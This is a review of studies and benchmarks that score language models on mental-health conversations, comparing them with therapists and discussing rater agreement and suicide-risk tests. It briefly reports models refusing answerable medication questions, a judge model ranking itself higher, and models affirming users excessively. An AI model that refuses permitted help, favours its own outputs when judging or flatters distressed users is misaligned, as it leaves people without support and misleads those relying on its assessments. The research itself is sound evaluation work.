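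The judge does about as well as a psychologist. Its average tau with the four psychologists is 0.27, slightly above their average with each other. Its prompt gave it some help by including five of the scored conversations as examples, with the psychologists' average scores. The comparison with the average psychologist also slightly favours the judge, because the researchers compared it with the average of all four psychologists, which is less noisy than the average of three they used for each psychologist. Still, replacing the judge with a single psychologist would probably not have made the scores more trustworthy.

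### What the disagreement does to the scores

With agreement this low, a single conversation's score is weak evidence of how well it went. A service could not use MindEval to pick out the conversations that went badly, since a second psychologist would often pick different ones.

An average over 50 conversations is much steadier than a single score. If each score has a random error of about one point, the typical error in the average is 1 ÷ √50, or 0.14 points, and the typical error in the difference between two models is about 0.2. The gap between the best and worst of the twelve models is 1.67 points, far too large to come from this noise. The top four are each separated from the next by only 0.07 or 0.08 points, which noise could explain.

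Pombal and colleagues nevertheless report that the differences among the top four are statistically significant. Their test addresses whether the same judge would probably score the same model higher with other patients, but it can't show that psychologists would agree. Averaging removes random errors but not consistent bias, so if the judge penalizes long replies more than most clinicians would, that bias will remain in the average over 50 conversations. The psychologists also scored only one of the twelve models in the final ranking, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct.

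The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. The published agreement rates imply that, of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve models, GPT-5 put 60 in the same order as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and Gemini put 57. Having GPT-5 play the patient also left the order of 57 pairs unchanged. The broad ranking is therefore robust. But GPT-5 ranked itself an average of 1.58 places higher than Claude did, while Gemini ranked itself 0.36 places lower. For this reason, Pombal recommends using judges from several model families.

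Pombal also reports that the three judges agree with each other more than with the psychologists, and leaves open whether the judges notice something that people miss. A bias common to language models would produce the same pattern, which is a reason to be careful about treating agreement among automated judges as evidence of quality.

### Scores for twelve models

All twelve models averaged below 4, from 2.16 for the smallest Qwen model to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

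| Model | Average | Clinical accuracy | Ethical conduct | Assessment | Alliance | AI-specific communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 3.79 | 4.58 | 3.62 | 4.03 | 3.11 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.53 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 3.79 | 4.35 | 3.67 | 3.66 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 3.74 | 4.51 | 3.52 | 3.62 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 3.48 | 3.54 | 4.12 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 2.59 |
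| Gemma 3 12B | 3.43 | 3.34 | 4.18 | 3.28 | 3.55 | 2.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.35 | 3.38 | 4.01 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 2.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.05 | 2.94 | 3.96 | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.86 | 2.80 | 3.95 | 2.64 | 2.86 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 2.82 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 2.99 | 2.96 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 2.59 | 2.55 | 1.84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.16 | 2.18 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.75 |

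Pombal and colleagues conclude that even the best models are "likely unsuitable for mental health applications". The scale only partly supports this. Scores of 1 and 2 mean serious problems, 3 and 4 mean acceptable work with notable limitations, and 5 and 6 mean exceptional work. The psychologists set the top of the scale so high that even good human therapists would rarely reach it. By these definitions, eight of the twelve models were acceptable on average. No human therapist took the test, so nobody knows whether 3.83 is lower than an ordinary session would score, or by how much.

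The level of the scores also depends on the judge. GPT-5 tended to give higher scores and Gemini lower ones. The researchers sensibly chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its scores were distributed most like the psychologists', but a different judge could shift the scores by 0.17 points, which is the gap between the best model's score and a 4.

Every model did worst on AI-specific communication and best on ethical conduct. Without the communication criterion, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have averaged 4.0. The psychologists' comments suggest that the low scores reflect more than annoying style. One described a conversation in which the model offered four options to a patient with severe depression and little energy, who could hardly be expected to weigh them. Another found that the models produced all the solutions without first asking what the patient thought, which could make a patient dependent. A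 third complaint was that the models kept patients comfortable when therapy would have required the patients to face something difficult. The psychologists also praised the models' consistency and the way some explained their own limits.

Part of the weakness seems easy to fix. The models averaged more than ten sentences per reply. When the researchers told them to write fewer than four, the average score and the worst scores rose, although the best scores fell. A single line in the prompt can therefore change the results, and a developer designing a service for distressed people would give the model more instructions than that.

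Larger models and reasoning models did not always rank higher. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly higher than the 27B version. The top four are all reasoning models, but so are the ninth and tenth.

### Severe symptoms and longer conversations

Scores fell on all five criteria when the patient had severe symptoms, by up to 5% compared with the average for all patients. Since about half of the patients are in the severe group, the gap between them and the milder half could be nearer 10%. For the best model, a 10% gap is less than 0.4 points. The comparison is based on about 25 patients in each group, and the groups may differ in more than severity. The lower scores are still worrying, because a poor reply can do the most harm to patients with severe symptoms.

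Extending the conversations from 20 messages to 40 also lowered the scores on every criterion, and Pombal and colleagues call the decline considerable. This is better evidence than the Georgia Tech study's because Pombal and colleagues fixed the length of the conversations, so the decline can't be due to harder patients having longer ones.

The result does not show why the scores fell. The researchers favour the explanation that the tested models handle long transcripts worse than short ones. But the judge scores the whole conversation at once, and small error rates add up, so a model whose replies stayed equally good throughout could still score lower over 20 replies than over ten. The simulated patient may also have lowered the scores. A patient who shares everything early and accepts each suggestion may have little left to talk about after 20 messages, and the conversation would start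 to repeat itself.

Scoring the first and second halves of the same 40-message conversations separately would help distinguish these explanations. If replies really deteriorate, the second half should score lower than the first, and the first half should score about the same as an ordinary 20-message conversation. Even 40 messages cover only one session, so MindEval can't reproduce the way a therapist and patient may fall out and make up over several months.

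The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous conversations, including those about imminent self-harm and threats to other people. An early version had a sixth criterion for safety and crisis management. The researchers dropped it because the models, including the one playing the patient, either responded safely throughout or refused to continue, so the scores hardly varied. This is weak evidence that the tested models are safe in a crisis, because they aren't tested on one if the simulated patient refuses to play someone in danger.

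### MentalHealthBench and criteria for each conversation

In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI criticizes most earlier evaluations for concentrating on emergencies and measuring success by broad criteria fixed in advance. OpenAI wanted to include more ordinary reasons people consult a chatbot, such as a difficult relationship, everyday stress or a friend who needs support. More than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped develop the benchmark, which is open for others to use.

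The most detailed figures come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated brief on a Chinese technology news site, so they need some caution. According to the brief, the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. They range from non-acute problems to high risk and emergencies, with users including adolescents, adults and carers. The experts, who come from 22 countries, wrote 5,262 weighted criteria, a little over four per conversation.

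OpenAI's earlier HealthBench, a general test of health advice, shows how weighted criteria work. Each criterion describes something a reply should or should not do and is worth a set number of points, negative for faults. An automated judge decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points available.

For example, a father might write that his teenage daughter has stopped seeing her friends. Experts could give 6 points for asking how long this has been going on and whether anything else has changed, 4 points for suggesting a way to raise the subject with her, and −5 for advising him to read her messages in secret. A reply containing both the questions and the advice to read her messages in secret would score 6 − 5 = 1 out of a possible 10 points, or 0.1.

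Raters should find it easier to agree on whether a reply asked a particular question than on whether a 20-message conversation deserves a 3 or a 4 for therapeutic alliance, which gives MentalHealthBench an advantage over MindEval. But its criteria cover only what experts thought of beforehand. With about four criteria per conversation, a reply can do something useful that no one listed and get no credit, or be cold in a way that no one thought to penalise.

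OpenAI describes MentalHealthBench as a test of responses in realistic conversations. In HealthBench, the tested model writes one reply to a prewritten conversation, and MentalHealthBench's 1,215 finished conversations would suit the same format. If MentalHealthBench uses that format, it shares the limits of other tests with prewritten conversations. MindEval avoids those limits, but its rubric is much less precise.

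Another concern is that OpenAI both writes the test and trains models that will be scored on it. Even if it keeps the test conversations out of training, it may train its models to give the kind of reply its experts prefer. Another developer's model could then lose points for a different but equally defensible style. Because the benchmark is open, independent researchers can look for this, as a hospital group has already done with part of HealthBench.

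### Whether the best models can be told apart

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on the mental-health conversations in HealthBench. The researchers work at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and had no external funding. A language model screened HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and three licensed clinicians reviewed the candidates without knowing the model's labels. The clinicians also reviewed 150 conversations the model had rejected. At least two clinicians judged nine of these relevant, so the researchers ran a second search. The final set has 610 conversations.

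Each tested model wrote one reply per conversation, and three automated judges from different developers scored it against the criteria physicians had written for HealthBench. The top five models were within 0.017 points of each other. Kimi K2.6 led with 0.627, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.624 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.620, while Grok 4.5 scored 0.612 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two of the five differed significantly.

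The test distinguishes strong models from weak ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led MindEval, came fourteenth with 0.527. Small scoring decisions can change the order at the top. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer ten conversations, many of them about psychiatric medication, and the researchers counted these refusals as replies. Excluding them would have raised its score to 0.631, ahead of Kimi K2.6.

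The three automated judges ranked the 20 models almost identically, with a tau between 0.93 and 0.95. This is not directly comparable to the 0.24 among MindEval's psychologists, which measures agreement on individual conversations. Flathers and colleagues ranked models by their averages over 610 conversations, which removes most of the noise. Their figure also measures only how well automated judges agree with each other, since the clinicians decided which conversations to include but did not score the replies.

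Flathers and colleagues also found that the newest model in three families scored below its predecessor. Kimi K3 was 0.059 behind Kimi K2.6, Claude Fable 5 was 0.029 behind Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.014 behind GPT-5.5. The first two gaps are clear, but the third is barely distinguishable from zero. Progress on other tasks evidently doesn't guarantee better scores on this test. It's less clear whether the newer models are worse for people in distress. Longer replies have more chances to meet the scoring criteria, so a model that learned to answer more briefly could lose points on this test and gain them on MindEval.

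The largest group of conversations, 112 of the 610, concerns mental health around pregnancy and birth. Anxiety and psychiatric medication come next. Only 19 conversations are about suicidality or self-harm, so five models that tie on the whole set could differ widely in how they respond to someone thinking about suicide.

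## Models compared with clinicians

Unlike MindEval and the Georgia Tech study, other studies have given therapists and models the same task or scored both on the same scale. Models usually do better than therapists when the task is to write a single answer. Results for whole sessions are mixed, and few comparisons involve anyone in danger.

### Asking and advising

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots the same two scripts of five or six messages each. In one, the user has a relationship problem that also involves the couple's parents. In the other, the user describes depression and social anxiety, and then suicidal thoughts. The therapists saw one message at a time on a survey form and typed a reply as if texting a real person. The next message was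 the same whatever they wrote. The chatbots were May 2024 versions and included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion apps Replika and Pi.

Two members of the research team, one of them with training in psychotherapy, then labelled what each reply did. These are the averages per therapist or chatbot:

| | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
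| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmations of something the user did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The therapists asked about two questions for every suggestion they made, while the chatbots asked about one for every two suggestions. Some of this difference comes from the chatbots' longer responses, since the therapists made more suggestions per 100 words. But length can't explain why the chatbots asked fewer questions, because they wrote more than three times as much as the therapists and asked half as many.

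Scholich and colleagues conclude that general-purpose chatbots are unsuitable for mental-health conversations, especially in a crisis. Much of their evidence is therapists' comments on six chat logs, which the therapists knew came from chatbots. The fixed script also limits the comparison because therapists' questions were never answered. The researchers could count the questions but not show what they would have achieved.

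More recent models behave differently when told to act as therapists. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts what therapists do into ten "moves", such as inquiry, reflecting the client's experience, explaining psychology, and practising a skill during the session. The researchers, mostly at Sword Health, the company that developed MindEval, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra real therapy transcripts up to a given point and had each write the therapist's next turn. The models asked questions far more often than the human therapists had, rarely explained anything, and often kept probing a subject after the client had said enough to move on.

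The older chatbots asked too few questions and explained a lot, while the newer models did the reverse. This difference probably comes more from the instructions than from the models' age. Scholich and colleagues tested chatbots as ordinary users find them, whereas Baldo and colleagues wrote a detailed clinician's prompt with psychologists. The human responses used for comparison also differed, with typed replies in the first study and transcribed speech in the second. When the newer models led a whole session with a simulated patient, GPT 5.6 Terra asked about half as many questions and offered three times as many reflections.

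Developers can change the balance of questions and other moves to some extent. Baldo and colleagues offered the ten moves as tools, so that a model had to choose one before replying. This roughly halved the average distance between the models' mix of moves and the therapists'. Listing the moves in the prompt instead had little effect. The researchers don't claim that the therapists' mix is better for patients, only that it is different.

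### Why good answers still get flagged

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of written answers. It uses 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous users. For each question, it compares answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the therapist's answer that got the most votes on the forum. One hundred mental-health professionals rated the 400 answers without knowing that models had written any of them, and each answer received five ratings. More than 70% of the raters were licensed, according to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*.

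| | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.56 | 17% |

The therapists came last on every measure, including safety. The raters didn't know who had written what, so they flagged therapists too for giving "medical advice", meaning treatment or diagnostic guidance that only a licensed professional should give, usually after assessing the person.

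Llama 3.3 had by far the best overall score and twice GPT-4's rate of flags. Specific answers probably explain both. Raters reward answers that fit the person's situation, but answers that are specific about what to do next tend to name a therapy technique or guess at a disorder, which can get them flagged. GPT-4 explicitly declined to answer about a third of the time and recommended a professional, which kept its flags down and probably lowered its overall score. The overall score is an average, so a few answers that overstep barely lower it.

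The problems raters flagged vary in seriousness. Raters objected when GPT-4 recommended specific medications to strangers, but also when models suggested mindfulness, which many self-help books recommend.

To study such failures directly, Li and colleagues had ten of the professionals write 120 questions, 20 designed to provoke each of six failures. Five other practitioners judged the replies of nine models. On the relevant questions, GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of its replies, speculated about symptoms in 60% and named specific medication in 47%. No other model exceeded 10% for medication. Yet GPT-5 seemed apathetic in only 15% of replies, compared with 70% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo, and made fewer unsupported assumptions. With so few questions per failure, small differences mean little, but these are large.

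*CounselBench* compares models with a weak human baseline. The therapists wrote their answers before 2022, on a public forum, for people they would never meet, and forum readers chose the best ones. The results support the claim that models write better forum posts than therapists did. This is relevant to someone who would otherwise post on a forum, but much less relevant to someone who has an appointment with a therapist.

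*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025) used a more suitable but very small human group. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping patients plan and resume worthwhile activities. Eight psychotherapists in training in Hannover, most of them already seeing patients, and six models from 2024 completed a questionnaire with ten therapy scenarios. For each scenario, they had to anticipate the patient's thoughts and feelings, outline how to continue, and write a reply. Two licensed psychotherapists rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each answer.

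The models averaged 4.21 and the trainees 3.18. The models led by 1.2 points on empathy but only 0.5 on adherence to the therapy's principles. The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study, while the models received the same materials in their prompts. On the second test, the trainees averaged 3.72 and the models 4.28, which narrowed the gap from about 1.0 to 0.6. The trainees' improvement was not statistically significant after correction, which is unsurprising with eight people.

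The format favoured the models. The trainees had 90 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice and 30 open questions by hand, less than two minutes per question. At that speed, people tend to leave out the sentence that acknowledges the patient's feelings, while a model can add it in almost no time.

### Scoring whole sessions

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, examines live sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that targets unhelpful thoughts and habits. A chatbot held one session with each of 65 young adults in mild to moderate distress. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that they were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. Sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages. A second model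 tracked the time and prompted the chatbot to move from one phase to the next.

Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to rate human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 or above counts as competent. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions.

The chatbot's adjusted score of 38.1 was only slightly below the average of 40.3 for human therapists, which the researchers calculated by combining 18 earlier studies that had used the scale. If the average human session barely passes, a large share of human sessions must fail too.

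The gap also depends heavily on the choice of human studies. Herbener and colleagues express it as *d*, the difference in standard deviations, where a negative number means that the chatbot did worse:

| Human studies | Number | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All in the overall comparison | 17 | −0.30 |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Medium methodological quality | 5 | +0.52 |

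The chatbot scored about the same as the therapists in the best studies and higher than those in the middling ones. Therapists scored 2.2 points higher overall, so those in the other six studies must have received much higher ratings. The gap may therefore come largely from weak studies with generous raters.

The raters also knew they were scoring a chatbot, which may have biased them against it. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which ratings of therapy transcripts depended heavily on whether people thought the speaker was a human or a machine.

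*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised, double-blind trial. Limbic, which makes mental-health software, ran the trial, and the figures here come from the company's summary. The 227 participants each had a live, unscripted session with a plain model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model plus Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 clinicians scored the anonymised transcripts. The models with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists on every dimension, including empathy, session structure and avoidance of harm. They also scored 43% higher than the plain models.

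This study has the strongest design of these comparisons, and its result favours AI. But only six therapists took part, all by text, according to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*. That is a small sample of a profession whose members differ widely in skill, however many participants there were. Clinicians rated Limbic's version above the therapists, but participants rated the two about equally. Limbic's summary compares its product with the plain models and with the therapists, but it doesn't compare the plain models with the therapists, which matters most to someone using an ordinary chatbot.

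By contrast, in a study in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 professionals and trainees rated a human therapist above ChatGPT on the same kind of scale. They read only two transcripts, one from each side, so the result shows which transcript they preferred but is almost no evidence about therapists and chatbots in general.

### Warmth, technique, challenge and risk

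The live CBT sessions help show where models and clinicians differ because the rating scale separates general from specific skills. The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, such as showing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. Together with the results on written answers, this makes it hard to argue that the better models lack warmth, at least in writing.

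In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) describe a "cognitive-affective gap", in which models give safe, sound information but less reliable emotional support. Two evaluators with psychiatric training rated 4,500 replies from nine models, without a human comparison group. Empathy did score lower than safety, at 4.03 against 4.89 out of 5. But guidance, which the researchers class as cognitive, scored lowest at 3.80, and interpretation, which they class as affective, scored 4.85. Under their grouping, the cognitive and affective scores both average about 4.3. The models were better at avoiding harm than at saying what to do. Several were small models that few people would choose for mental-health support.

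Technique is a clearer weakness. In the CBT sessions, the chatbot had trouble identifying a student's key beliefs, guiding the student towards an insight, and fitting the method to the person. *Move by Move* similarly found that models continued exercises a human therapist had begun, but almost never started one when they led the session. Even with the moves available as tools, practising a skill made up at most 2% of their moves in those sessions.

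*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) examines how well models handle ruptures, which are strains in the relationship between client and therapist, for example when a client feels misunderstood and withdraws. The models labelled ruptures almost perfectly, but experts rated their attempts at repair as only moderately effective. The models relied on explicit wording in single messages and kept returning to a few strategies, while the experts drew on the whole conversation and varied their approach with the situation.

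Whether models challenge people enough is harder to establish. Herbener told PsyPost that assessing chatbots may require new methods that account for their tendency to affirm users excessively, since challenging a client's beliefs is often important for change. But the five psychologists who labelled transcripts for *Move by Move* agreed poorly on which turns were challenges (0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters), though they agreed well on which were inquiries (0.71). MindEval's psychologists complained that models keep patients too comfortable, which is plausible, but these studies don't measure it reliably.

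Researchers have very little evidence for comparing how models and clinicians manage risk. Herbener and colleagues excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, for good ethical reasons. Baldo and colleagues left crises out of their analysis. Scholich and colleagues' second script includes suicidal thoughts, but it is a single scripted case. Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal people at random to an unproven chatbot, so most of what they know about how models handle risk comes from simulated patients and clinician-written criteria.

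### What therapists lose by typing

Therapists normally work by talking. They hear hesitation, see a client's posture, let a silence run on, and return the next week to something that didn't go well. They lose nearly all of this when they type one reply to a stranger, while a chatbot usually works in text anyway. The therapists in these comparisons were also either research participants filling in a form or forum contributors, so they had little reason to write at length.

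How unfair these comparisons are depends on the question. They are fairly good for judging whether a model or a therapist would write the better reply to someone who types out a problem, but they can't show whether that person should use a model instead of seeing a therapist.

These studies are also biased against the models because most of the models tested date from 2024, and several newer generations have appeared since. Current models may do better, but newer models did not always beat their predecessors on *HealthBench-Psych*, and GPT-5 was worse than older models at staying out of the doctor's role.

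*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), a randomised trial in *JAMA Network Open*, measured whether distressed university students got better. After 12 weeks, students who used the AI agent had anxiety scores 2.17 points lower than those in face-to-face therapy, according to ReachMD. This is a modest but useful difference on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

However, the AI group also scored 2.15 points lower on anxiety than the control group, almost the same as its difference from the face-to-face therapy group. The students in therapy therefore ended up about as anxious as the controls. The trial is decent evidence that the AI agent helped, but weak evidence that it works better than therapy, because the therapy apparently did little for anxiety. A treatment that worked as well as CBT usually does could have outperformed the agent.

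### How far psychiatrists agree

All the comparisons that rely on ratings assume that experts can recognise a good reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Stanford in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 single replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They didn't know which model had written each reply, and they used a detailed rubric that they had practised with together for 90 minutes.

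They agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies:

ICC = variation between replies ÷ (variation between replies + variation from raters and error)

It was 0.269 overall, ranging from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. By the usual convention, values below 0.40 are poor.

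Interviews suggested why the three psychiatrists rated replies differently. One put safety first and accepted most replies that wouldn't hurt anyone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third looked for attention to culture and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI. Few did, so the third psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 for boundaries, while the first gave an average of 3.8.

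Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies and that averaging the psychiatrists' judgments produces a compromise none of them holds. This is convincing for the second psychiatrist's worry about coldness, which no definition will settle, but less convincing for boundaries. A rubric could ask separately whether the reply mentions being an AI, which anyone can check. The psychiatrists would then disagree only about how much that matters.

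The low ICC also exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the ICC falls when replies are similar in quality, even if the raters are just as consistent. Suppose raters and error contribute a variance of 0.5. If the replies range from awful to excellent, with a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.75. If the replies are fairly similar, with a variance of 0.2, the ICC is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29. Jafari and colleagues used replies from four mainstream models, and many of those replies were probably decent. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from their average by about half a point.

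This helps to explain why agreement looks so much higher on other panels. *CounselBench*'s raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for overall quality, but they were comparing answers from four sources that differed greatly in quality. The type of question also matters. Clinicians' agreement reached 0.77 in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of the suicide-risk test VERA-MH, while the average tau among MindEval's psychologists was 0.24.

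The Stanford psychiatrists disagreed more when the stakes were higher. Their average deviation was 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small. Jafari and colleagues state that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but in their table, replies that might reinforce hallucinations caused slightly more.

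More raters would make the average steadier. If a single rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If one psychiatrist's ratings have a reliability (*r*) of 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.53. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, would take nine psychiatrists overall and 32 for the boundaries factor. Few studies can afford to have nine psychiatrists rate each reply, and another nine with a different mix of philosophies might give a different average rating.

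When comparing models with clinicians, the most important thing is to have the same people rate both. The most lenient of the three psychiatrists gave scores averaging 0.55 points higher than the strictest. If one had rated the models and the other the therapists, a gap of that size could have appeared even if the models and therapists performed equally well. *CounselBench*, the behavioural activation study and Limbic's trial avoid this problem because blinded raters scored both, so each rater's strictness affected both sets of scores. Herbener and colleagues had to compare their own raters' scores with those from earlier studies, and a modest difference in strictness could explain their gap of 2.2 points out of 66.

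Even when the same raters score models and clinicians, the result can depend on what the raters value. A panel of psychiatrists who put safety first could prefer a cautious model to a therapist who takes a risk to keep someone talking, while an equally competent panel that cares more about engagement could prefer the therapist.

### Where automated judges can be trusted

Li and colleagues also had nine automated judges score the *CounselBench* answers on the same criteria the professionals used. Most judges scored the answers too generously, especially for factual accuracy. On toxicity they gave everything the best possible score, including answers that professionals had flagged as harmful. When asked to pick out problem sentences, most judges found none of the toxic or incorrect ones that at least two professionals had marked.

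The researchers emphasize that every judge, unlike the professionals, preferred Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4. This difference means little, because the professionals rated the two models only 0.02 apart. The missed sentences are far more worrying.

The judges did little better on the questions designed to provoke failures, even when given a definition and an example of each failure. They matched the practitioners' verdicts 63% to 74% of the time. But the practitioners found the targeted failure in only about 26% of replies, so a judge that passed every reply would also have been right about 74% of the time. The F1 score is more informative, since it combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.50. That score and its 70% accuracy imply that it caught roughly 57% of the failures and that more than half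 of its warnings were false alarms.

Automated judges are much better at describing what a reply does. *Move by Move* had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash label each turn five times and kept the majority label. These labels agreed with the psychologists' at an average alpha of 0.64, while the psychologists agreed with each other at 0.63. On challenges, the model also agreed with the psychologists more than they agreed with each other, but its alpha of 0.47 was still low.

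A researcher can therefore reasonably let a model count questions, suggestions or exercises across thousands of transcripts. Clinicians still need to decide whether a reply could harm someone, and they should also read a sample of the replies that the model judge passed, because any failures it missed will be among them. A newer judge may not be better at spotting failures. GPT-5 was the only one of the nine judges whose ranking of the *CounselBench* answers resembled the professionals', but it scored 0.49 at spotting failures, the same as the older GPT-4.1.

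## Suicide risk in VERA-MH and DistressBench

Most of the tests described so far include few people in danger, but VERA-MH and DistressBench deal specifically with suicide risk. VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, which sells mental-health care to employers and health plans, and DistressBench comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. On both tests, models are much better at noticing that someone may be suicidal than at doing everything clinicians expect them to do next.

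### What clinicians do

When someone may be suicidal, clinicians try to notice the signs, ask about them directly, judge how urgent the danger is, guide the person to human help, and stay supportive throughout.

In the earlier example, a man remarks that his family would manage fine without him. A clinician would ask him plainly whether he is thinking about suicide, because a question like "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" invites him to say no. If he says he is thinking about suicide, the clinician asks whether he has a plan, whether he could carry it out, and whether anyone is with him. If he is in immediate danger, he needs emergency services, someone to stay with him, and to be kept away from anything he could use to hurt himself. If the danger is less urgent, a crisis line, an appointment and a call to a friend may be enough. The clinician also asks what might stop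 him from calling, because a crisis line is little help if he is afraid of what will happen when he rings it.

Judging urgency is hard even for professionals. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that predictions based on risk factors alone do only slightly better than chance. In the largest study it reviews, researchers asked three older models each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, after clinicians had graded the questions by risk. With some exceptions, the models answered the lowest-risk questions and declined the highest-risk ones, but they didn't reliably distinguish the levels in between.

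### Simulated patients who hold things back

VERA-MH stands for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health. The current version, which Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH*, has 100 simulated patients. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide. The other ten are at no risk, so the test can catch models that treat ordinary unhappiness as a suicide risk.

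The profiles also differ in past suicidal thoughts, isolation, recent events, access to care and willingness to disclose. A patient who discloses little may only hint at suicidal thoughts, so the tested model has to ask about them. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per patient, each with up to 30 turns. They instructed the model playing the patient to leave once further conversation seemed unlikely to be useful, and many of the simulated patients left in apparent frustration. Letting patients leave is sensible because real users can also close the chat.

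An automated judge then answers up to 35 questions about the conversation, most of them yes or no. In each of the rubric's five dimensions, it checks for the most serious fault first. The first fault it finds determines the rating for that dimension, either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm". If it finds none, the rating is "best practice". Developers can see which fault caused a bad rating. But one different answer can move a rating from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the judge doesn't count further faults in the same dimension.

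### How clinicians used the rubric

For the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Spring Health had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro talk with an earlier set of ten simulated patients. Three different models took turns playing the patients, which produced 90 conversations. Three of Spring Health's clinicians rated each conversation, from a group of six, without knowing which model they were rating. That makes 270 ratings per dimension:

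| Dimension | Best practice | Rated "high potential for harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notices statements that may indicate suicide risk | 4 (1%) |
| Confirms risk | Asks a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts or safety | 145 (54%) |
| Guides to human care | Gives specific crisis resources, encourages professional help and human contact, and addresses obstacles | 134 (50%) |
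| Supportive conversation | Works with the user and validates feelings without reinforcing suicidal thinking | 2 (1%) |
| Follows AI boundaries | Is open about its limits and doesn't diagnose the user or replace human help | 37 (14%) |

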